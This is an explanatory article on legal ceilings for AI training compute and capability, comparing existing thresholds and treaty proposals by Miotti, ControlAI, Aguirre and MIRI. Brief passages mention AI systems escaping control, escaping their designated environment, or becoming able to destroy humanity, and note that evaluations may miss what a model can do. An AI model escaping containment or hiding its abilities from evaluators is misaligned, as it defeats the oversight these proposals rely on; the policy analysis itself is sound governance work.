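# Legal ceilings on AI training compute and AI capability in national law

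## What a statutory ceiling on AI training is

A statutory ceiling on AI training is a law that forbids anyone to build an AI system using more than a fixed amount of computation or with more than a fixed level of ability. No country is known to have enacted such a law by December 2026, though bills on superintelligence (AI that would exceed human ability across most domains) had come before the British Parliament and the US Congress that September. Several existing laws, among them the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, contain computation figures that determine when a developer takes on duties, but these figures do not limit how much computation a developer may use.

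### Training runs and training compute

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model data, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer. A language model is trained on text to predict each next token (a word or part of a word), across trillions of tokens. A training run is one such process from start to finish. The long first stage is called pre-training. Developers then add post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

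Training a model consists of arithmetic operations, which can be counted. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number that went into producing the model. A machine's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so running one for a week comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 19 followed by 19 zeros. Even specialists mix up the units. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the threshold in one Californian bill as 10^26 operations "per second", a speed that would take about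 320 billion A100s.

For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work each token causes. Running it through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and saw roughly 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training, which gives

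6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure, also calculated from parameter count and dataset size. That much compute would take about 200,000 A100s a week at full speed, which real clusters never reach. This method covers only pre-training, and only for models that use all their parameters on every token. There is a separate dispute over whether a statute should also count reinforcement learning, failed runs or the generation of synthetic data.

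In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In October, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, gave a figure of almost 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than fifty million times the figure for GPT-1 in 2018.

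Other leading models took much less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP and often far under, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that this total includes post-training. A commenter there adds that "most" leaves room for the biggest Claude models to have used more. So companies competing at the same frontier may be using amounts of compute that differ by a factor of ten, and a single statutory ceiling would affect them very differently.

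### Ceiling, threshold, licence

If a statute contains the figure 10^26 FLOP and a developer is planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the consequences depend on the kind of statute.

If the figure is a trigger threshold, a developer that crosses it must notify a regulator, run some tests and perhaps publish a safety plan, but can still lawfully train the model. If the figure belongs to a licensing law, the developer must apply to an authority, and the run is lawful once the authority approves it. If the figure is a compute ceiling, a run above it is illegal, even if the developer has excellent security and a persuasive safety case.

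A capability ceiling forbids building a system that can do certain stated things, however much computation that takes. A law might, for instance, prohibit any system that can design its own more capable successor without human help. A developer who built such a system with a tenth of the usual compute would break the capability ceiling while complying with a compute ceiling. The drawback is that developers can only forecast a model's abilities before training it, whereas they can calculate the compute a planned run will use.

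These categories overlap. A ceiling with a broad power to grant exemptions is close to a licensing scheme, and a licensing scheme under which no licence is ever granted is a ceiling in practice. A workable test is whether a developer willing to do everything the statute requires could lawfully carry out the training run. If it could, the statute is a threshold or a licensing scheme; otherwise, it is a ceiling.

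A statutory ceiling is set by law, unlike the limits AI companies have begun to discuss for themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that labs each adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss is the error a model makes when it predicts text. A lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a set standard. Such a promise binds only the companies that make it, and they can withdraw it.

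### The laws that already use a number

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler explain that, under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider that does these things may train at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. The Commission can go further under Article 93 and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to what reaches the European market, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

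The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP led to paperwork and testing for AI models that reach it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, including the original GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. A ban at that level would have made all 33 illegal to train in the EU.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. When SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded the bill in July 2025, his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Under the law as passed, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain means to check their claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes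 the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. A law with that purpose presupposes that frontier training continues, since the evidence comes from the models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53, the RAISE Act and a third law in Illinois under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California may go further. In November 2026 the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards restrict developers more than disclosure requirements do, but a developer that meets them can still train models.

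The oldest of these thresholds, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, lost legal force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the US government about any model, under way or planned, that would take more than 10^26 operations to train, and to report their security measures and safety test results. It did not require them to get permission before starting a training run.

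None of these measures forbids a training run, however large. A compute ceiling would use the same unit of measurement but forbid runs above a set limit.

### Why count operations at all

A compute ceiling limits the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, although legislators who worry about AI worry about what it can do. The first argument for limiting compute is that it correlates with ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, and lower loss tends to come with greater ability. Particular abilities improve less smoothly as compute increases. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the development of GPT-3, where early versions could barely do arithmetic and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

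A developer can also state the approximate compute for a large run before training begins, because it has to plan the run, book the chips and budget for them, whereas tests of dangerous capability require a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that the company supplying the computers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing any trade secrets. Outsiders without that access produce much less accurate figures. For many of the models on its list of 33, Epoch AI had to infer compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models with known totals. That is a wide margin for a ceiling, so an enforceable one would have to rely on the records of developers or their suppliers.

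A high ceiling would not affect universities and small companies, because they can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. Epoch AI estimated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of it at that time, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. An inspector who watched only the well-known labs would therefore miss most of the world's capacity, and would miss less by watching the largest owners instead.

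These are good reasons to use compute, and the most careful arguments for doing so propose a modest use. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls for treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler want an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, after which more precise tests, such as evaluations of what the model can do, determine which safeguards it needs. They think compute alone should generally not determine this, because it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They do allow for precautionary measures based on compute if a regulator can lift them when they turn out to be unnecessary, which is about as close as their argument comes to supporting a ceiling.

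Their caution has a practical basis, because a ceiling that catches a harmless model prevents it from being built, and nobody finds out that it was harmless. A filter that catches the same model only makes the developer spend some time and money on tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one under either approach, but a filter usually comes with other checks, while a ceiling alone does nothing about dangerous models below the limit.

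Critics think compute fails even as a filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have imposed safety plans and a duty of reasonable care for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They write that this number was a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4 and was not based on any research finding. But the next important model, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed its gains to reinforcement learning and to extra computation while answering (inference compute). Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, for example those that spend above a certain amount each year on AI research.

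Events in 2026 strengthened this objection. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute limits are hard to cheat, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold ends up with a weaker model. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually. By December 2026, 机器之心 reports, Kaplan was arguing that algorithmic progress had come to dominate, and that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had been asking since June for the threshold at which large developers become regulated to be lowered to 10^25. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. But the total compute of a single run, which is what a compute ceiling limits, has become a weaker guide to a model's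 ability.

The case for compute as a filter therefore does not by itself justify a ceiling. A supporter of a ceiling has to argue either that letting a dangerous model through would be so much worse than blocking a harmless one that a crude limit is justified, or that no better measure will be available before training starts. Both positions are defensible, but Heim and Koessler did not aim to defend either.

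### Judging how far a proposal has got

Reports that a country is "considering" a limit on AI can mean almost anything, from a think tank's draft to a bill about to pass. Five stages help to tell them apart:

1. **Text drafted.** Someone has written the prohibition in statutory language. This takes no legislator's support, though it does force the drafter to choose a number or define a capability.
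2. **Bill introduced.** At least one legislator has put their name to it. In the US Congress any member can do this, and most bills go no further.
3. **Hearing or debate held.** Legislators have spent time on the proposal and critics have had a chance to answer it on the record.
4. **Government support.** Ministers, a president or a governor back it. This counts for most in Britain, where the government controls the bulk of the time in the House of Commons and a bill without its help rarely becomes law.
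5. **Vote.** A committee or a full chamber has decided, and members have had to take a side.

California's SB 1047 set a threshold above which its requirements would apply, but it did not limit the size of a training run. The bill entered the state Senate in February 2024 and passed the legislature, and the governor vetoed it that September.

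## Proposals for a fixed limit on training compute

Most proposals for a compute ceiling come from nonprofits and individual researchers, and most take the form of a treaty. Governments that joined would promise to outlaw training runs above the treaty's limit in their own countries, so the ceiling would apply to developers through national law. Among the main proposals, the lowest outright ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The highest starts at 10^27 FLOP, which the largest known models were only just approaching in late 2026.

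### The first attempts, in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter did not define a measure of power, so a lab planning a new model could not have worked out whether the pause applied to it. Over the following months several people proposed replacing the phrase with a quantity of compute.

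A LessWrong post from that year proposed two thresholds. Above the lower one, the "Frontier" threshold, government or international inspectors would monitor the training run, test the model for dangerous abilities during it, and have the power to pause it. Above the "Horizon" threshold, training would be banned by default. A developer could get an exception only if a supermajority of an expert board found its safety measures convincing and every participating country agreed. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and the board could vote to lower them quickly after a discovery that let developers get more capability from the same compute. Because every participating country would have a veto, few developers could have counted on an exception, so the Horizon threshold would probably have worked as a ceiling.

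*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture. Its members would prohibit any AI system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. They would also regulate developers of systems at or above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, who would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence without giving a compute figure. The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and a future international agency would take over adjusting both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

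The ban covers possession and use as well as development, and it has no exception for existing models, so a country that joined in 2023 would have had to take GPT-4 away from its users. A single A100 chip running at full speed would reach the Danger Threshold in a little over five weeks, so regulation would cover university laboratories and even some hobbyists.

The draft is far too lenient in one respect, though. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition would exclude almost all the computation in a 16-bit training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the copy of the draft that one of Miotti's collaborators posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also requires only two ratifications to enter into force, even if neither country has a large AI developer. Any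 member can leave on six months' notice.

Other treaty drafts followed the same pattern with different numbers. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that the thresholds were generally lower than those in actual or proposed legislation. Trager and others suggested that regulation begin at 10^24 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25, along with parameter counts and expected capabilities. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti's threshold as 10^21, which is where his regulation starts, although his ban starts a thousand times higher.

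Their own recommendation is milder. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold and could pause work that posed unacceptable risks. The threshold is not a ceiling, because a developer that satisfied the auditors could continue above it.

Some of the figures treated as proposals were meant only as examples. In 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department that included compute thresholds for licensing, and commentators took them as recommendations. One of the report's writers replied in a comment on *On the Gladstone Report*, a LessWrong post, that every figure was only an example of how a regulator might calculate consistent thresholds. The writer said the field was moving too fast for the report to fix them.

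### ControlAI's plan and its licences

In October 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass their own laws and set up regulators. International institutions would follow, to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the drafters used the 20-year goal to check whether their measures would last that long if governments adopted all of them.

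ControlAI has proposed a national licensing scheme to lawmakers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for the United States, calls for an independent agency that would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and to get one they would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically if the product was much like one already licensed and added no significant capability. ControlAI has also written a British version of the brief with the same numbers, and another version for use in any country.

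The training and compute figures work together. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP/s has the peak speed of about 320 A100s. To reach 10^25 FLOP it would need

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds

or a little over three years without a break. An operator too small to need a compute licence would therefore struggle to carry out a licensable training run in secret. Miotti described a related measure in the interview, a fairly high cap on the total computing power of any one data centre. The aim was to let governments calculate in advance how long a cheat would need to finish an illegal run, much as nuclear inspectors estimate a country's "breakout time" to a bomb.

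A developer with a licence can train above ControlAI's 10^25 figure, so it isn't a ceiling. The outright bans in the briefs apply to models of any size and concern what a system is or does. No AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape from its designated environment, or improve other AIs. Nor may anyone develop a system without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.

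This last condition could make the licence work almost as a ceiling. Miotti gave the example of a developer who proves that a model has no knowledge of chemistry by showing that its training data contained none. Few developers of general-purpose models could offer that kind of proof, since they train on an enormous range of text, and a strict regulator might refuse nearly all of them. The American brief also contains a wording error that would be disastrous in a statute. It bars developing AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, permits only systems that nobody can show to be safe. The British brief states the condition correctly.

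Under all three versions, a board of experts could change the thresholds and order a model shut down. ControlAI's version for any country would also let the regulator withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges against developers who broke the capability bans. According to Miotti, *A Narrow Path* would also allow more advanced research at an international laboratory under military-grade security. The laboratory would do work that private companies could not, and share the results with member countries after proving them safe.

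### Keep the Future Human

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes the highest ceiling. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high capability, autonomy and generality. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes that every jurisdiction hosting AI systems impose two hard limits. One is 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output, counted by a method that includes much more than the training run. The other is 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system runs.

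Miotti's treaty and ControlAI's briefs have no equivalent of this second limit. It restricts inference compute, which a ceiling on training alone does not, so it would affect a company that trained a modest model and then used a vast number of chips for its reasoning. At the A100's peak speed, reaching 10^20 FLOP/s would require about 320,000 chips working as one system.

The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's essay give an example of how the limits might come into force with almost no involvement from Congress. The US executive branch first asks companies, on national security grounds, to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there. The executive branch also presses other governments to do the same, and can lift the pause if they refuse.

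Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency would require developers to register all runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip manufacturers would have to ensure that chips in a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 3,200 A100s, need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing.

After that, the United States, China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agreed compute limits would "take legal force in the signatory countries" only at the end of this sequence. Until then, the 10^27 figure would rest on a request with no legal force. The agency could later lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could offer something as strong as a provable guarantee of safety.

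Under Aguirre's proposal, a country could move faster by setting the limit through statute or executive order. He doesn't expect a purely national ban to achieve much, because developers can generally get around it by relocating. He thinks the United States and China must at least each decide not to build superintelligence, and then bind themselves through an agreement they can verify.

Below the ceiling, Aguirre grades systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would have to register a system that is strong in two of these before training it. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan first. Systems above either compute limit fall in the top tier, and training or deploying them would be illegal until an international agreement raised the cap. An earlier table of tiers by the Future of Life Institute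 (2023) linked 10^26 FLOP to systems with the potential for major harm. Aguirre uses compute only to define the prohibited tier and as one way to exempt small models from the strict liability he wants for dangerous ones.

He thinks a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. His limit is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing to deal with AGI. He also expects that faster chips will bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and that better algorithms may require lowering the limit or make it irrelevant.

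By the usual way of counting compute, a ceiling at 10^27 would have left every known model up to the autumn of 2026 legal. But GPT-6 Astra was already close to the limit, and the next generation would exceed it if frontier training runs keep growing at their recent rate.

### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants a ceiling a thousand times lower. Its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards. The coalition would also restrict dangerous AI research but preserve access to safe, current AI applications.

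MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the fifteen articles describes the race to superintelligence as a coordination problem. Nobody gains from building machines that escape control, but AI also brings real benefits, so a country that held back alone would lose out. This is why the text is an agreement between states and not a model statute. Each member would still have to stop the forbidden training runs within its own borders, which in most countries would take legislation.

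MIRI proposes the same ceiling as Miotti but treats existing models differently. Miotti's draft would make it illegal to possess or use any model above it, while MIRI would allow safe current applications to continue and focus on restricting new training. A ceiling at this level would greatly reduce the scale of training, whereas Aguirre's would come closer to freezing it. Meta used about 38 times MIRI's limit to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had listed by mid-2025 used at least ten times the limit.

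A limit of 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22, would also affect much smaller developers. About 1,000 A100s at full speed could reach the limit in a little over five weeks, and around 50 could reach the monitoring level in one week. A limit of 10^27 would leave universities and small companies alone, as compute rules are usually said to do, but a limit with monitoring from 10^22 hardly would.

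It makes sense to pair a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP with restrictions on research. If algorithms keep improving, developers will be able to train a more capable model within that limit every year, and a limit on compute alone would gradually lose its effect. MIRI's team regards its thresholds as a best guess for where to start.

Other groups that want to slow AI down describe their goal in years. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan in July 2026 whose writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that superintelligence should arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than in one. A compute ceiling that rose on a schedule would be one way to spread out progress, as the LessWrong rules of 2023 were meant to do.

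### The limits compared

The table applies each set of figures to a new training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Lighter rules from | Ban on training above | Legal form | A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP (regulation) | 10^24 FLOP | Treaty, carried out by national law | Illegal, if 16-bit operations count |
| Bilge, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Treaty | Illegal |
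| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | No fixed figure; bans on capabilities | National law | Legal with a licence |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP (registration) | 10^27 FLOP, plus 10^20 FLOP/s in use | US executive action, then a treaty | Legal once registered |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP | Treaty led by the US and China | Illegal |

Training a model that Meta released to the public in 2024 would thus be a crime under some of these schemes and require only paperwork under others. Aguirre and MIRI also disagree about the current industry. Aguirre wants to keep it and stop it short of superintelligence, while MIRI thinks it has already gone past the point where training is safe to scale.

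Under these proposals, a national parliament would have little say over the compute limit once the scheme was running. Miotti gives the power to set it to a yearly conference and later to an agency, ControlAI to a board of experts, and Aguirre to an international body. Delegating this power is practical because a figure in a statute can go out of date faster than a legislature can amend it. But it also means that officials, possibly in another country, could make a lawful training run illegal without a vote in the national parliament, which courts in some countries may not accept.

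### From a number to a capability ban

ControlAI no longer argues mainly for a compute limit. Its 2026 bill for the British Parliament would ban superintelligence itself, and a similar effort was under way in the United States, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026).

The change was less abrupt than it looks, because these texts had included a ban on superintelligence from the start. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty combined that ban with a numerical ceiling on training compute. ControlAI's later briefs used a compute threshold only to determine who needed a licence, and their outright bans all applied to capabilities and behaviour. The 2026 bill continues this shift away from a fixed compute limit.

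Miotti had also acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute interview that compute is only a proxy for intelligence, though a very good one, because better algorithms and inference compute can improve a model without more training compute. At the time, he proposed adding a second test that was effectively a capability limit. Governments would compare AI systems with human remote workers and treat any system that did better as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute it had used.

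These remarks came from someone defending a plan that still included compute limits, so they are not ControlAI's stated reasons for the 2026 bill. But they fit it well, and the algorithmic progress that Kaplan described in late 2026 makes them more persuasive than they were in 2024.

Miotti pointed out that developers who know the scaling laws still cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. He gave this as a reason not to rely on compute alone, but it is just as much of a problem for a law that bans a capability itself.

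## How the number would be chosen

The difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do is also the starting point of the case for a low compute limit. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this case in a LessWrong post about the figures in its draft agreement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some amount of computation, combined with the algorithms of the day, is enough to train a dangerous system.
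2. Nobody knows what that amount is.
3. Nobody can tell what a model is capable of until after training, when it may be too late to contain it.
4. The limit should therefore be lower than the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough.

The team is mainly concerned about superintelligence, which MIRI's draft defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

People who think superintelligence needs a new scientific idea will reject the argument. In their view, no amount of computation is enough with present methods, so a ceiling would stop useful models without preventing superintelligence. Very little computation may instead be enough. One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be sufficient, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can perform in about a day. No government could enforce a limit that low, and the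 commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on one.

Hardly anyone claims to know how much compute would be dangerous, but there is some evidence. By the autumn of 2026, developers had used nearly 10^27 FLOP on a single model without producing a superintelligence by MIRI's definition. This suggests that the dangerous amount is higher for the methods they used, but it is a poor guide to what the same amount of compute would produce with the methods of 2028.

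A developer can test a model before training ends, because training produces intermediate versions called checkpoints. Under MIRI's draft, monitors of the medium-sized runs it permits could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. A government could watch larger runs in the same way instead of banning them. MIRI's team replies that tests are unreliable, since evaluators may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and test scores are a poor guide to how it will behave in the outside world. Aguirre gives another reason for stopping early, which would hold even if the tests were perfect. Once a company has spent a great deal on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and other people will be tempted to steal or leak it.

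The weakest step is the last one, from ignorance to a low limit. Read literally, it would take the limit down to the commenter's 10^20 FLOP or lower. The team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't go that far, because it also wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it accepts that too low a limit would waste a lot of value. So it is really weighing costs against benefits. Raising the limit is worthwhile as long as

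added benefit > added probability of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe

If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny increase in its probability outweighs a large benefit. But nobody knows the probability, so two people who weigh risks and benefits this way can still choose very different limits.

### Why scaling laws do not give the danger point

Scaling laws link training compute to a model's prediction error, or loss, so they look like the obvious way to find the danger point. In their simplest form,

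loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

where C is training compute and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Developers use the formula to forecast the loss of a much larger run. A regulator would have to use it backwards, by picking the loss at which a model becomes dangerous and solving for the compute:

C = C₀ ÷ loss^(1/α)

Nobody knows which loss value to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that loss means little unless it is tied to a real ability. One approach is to ask how low the loss must be before people cannot distinguish the model's output from the real thing. Another is to link loss or compute to benchmark scores, but the benchmark has to reflect what the model can do in practice, which is hard to achieve.

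A small error in the chosen loss also produces a large error in the compute. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that established these laws reported an α of about 0.05, so 1/α is about 20. Misjudging the dangerous loss by 10% therefore changes the corresponding compute by a factor of seven or eight, close to the tenfold difference between 10^24 and 10^25.

The constants also hold only for a fixed set of algorithms and fixed data quality. The team thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped progress on both, but not while both are improving quickly. Recent results support this. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, higher than even the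 trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Freezing capability or leaving room

A compute ceiling can aim to stop anyone from ever training a model more capable than those that already exist, or to prevent only superintelligence. The first aim would suit someone worried about jobs, for whom even a slightly better model matters. Drafters can base that ceiling on known models, with a margin for better algorithms. To prevent only superintelligence, they have to estimate where the danger begins.

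MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, but its proposed ceiling is low enough to act as a freeze. It expects AI to become dangerous at some level above the best existing models but doesn't know how far above, so it recommends staying below them as a precaution. Its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is less than the compute used to train several models that were near the frontier in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24, according to MIRI) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

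The gap is meant to leave a buffer against better algorithms, but it is thin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. On those assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP under the new agreement would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing, so the buffer would be gone before the agreement began.

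The team also worried about how close existing models were to being dangerous. By late 2025, AI companies were saying they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. A low limit makes violations harder to spot. The team noted that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but gave this little weight.

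The ceiling is low enough that it would have made OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which became the first ChatGPT in 2022, illegal. Bhatia gives its training compute as 2.6 × 10^24 operations. GPT-2 took about 5 × 10^21 in 2019, according to Bhatia, so it would not have needed monitoring.

Aguirre's reason for a limit of 10^27 FLOP is that no system had been trained with that much compute as of March 2025. The largest run on Epoch AI's list at that time was xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so his limit was roughly twice as high. He allows that a higher or lower limit might be justified once people better understand how ability grows with compute. He calls compute a very imperfect proxy but values it as a "hard backstop" that inspectors can measure. Because liability and licensing would also apply, the limit doesn't have to stop every dangerous system.

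Aguirre's reasoning depends heavily on its date, because a limit set comfortably above every existing model rises the longer legislators wait to choose it. In late 2026, a drafter using this method would have to go higher than 10^27, since GPT-6 Astra had almost reached it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set a strict limit on total training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two, Aguirre's and Miotti's, at 10^27. Miotti's limit is a thousand times the threshold for the ban in his 2023 treaty draft, and his proposal's lower tiers match the thresholds for ControlAI's licences.

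### What each ceiling would catch

The table shows how many known models exceed each possible ceiling and what it would cost to rent the chips for a run of that size.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Known models above it | Their developers | Chip rental for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) | At least 14 | $1 million to $1.5 million |
| 10^25 | 33, and possibly 22 more (mid-2025) | 12 | $10 million to $15 million |
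| 10^26 | At least 3 (late 2026) | At least 2 | $100 million to $150 million |
| 10^27 | None | None | $1 billion to $1.5 billion |

The range in the top row is MIRI's estimate. Epoch AI counted the 33 models and could not rule out another 22. The 12 developers of those 33 models include Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco as well as the best-known American companies. A threshold of 10^24 would also cover DeepSeek and Alibaba. The three models above 10^26 are Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right. The mid-2025 counts are certainly too low by now.

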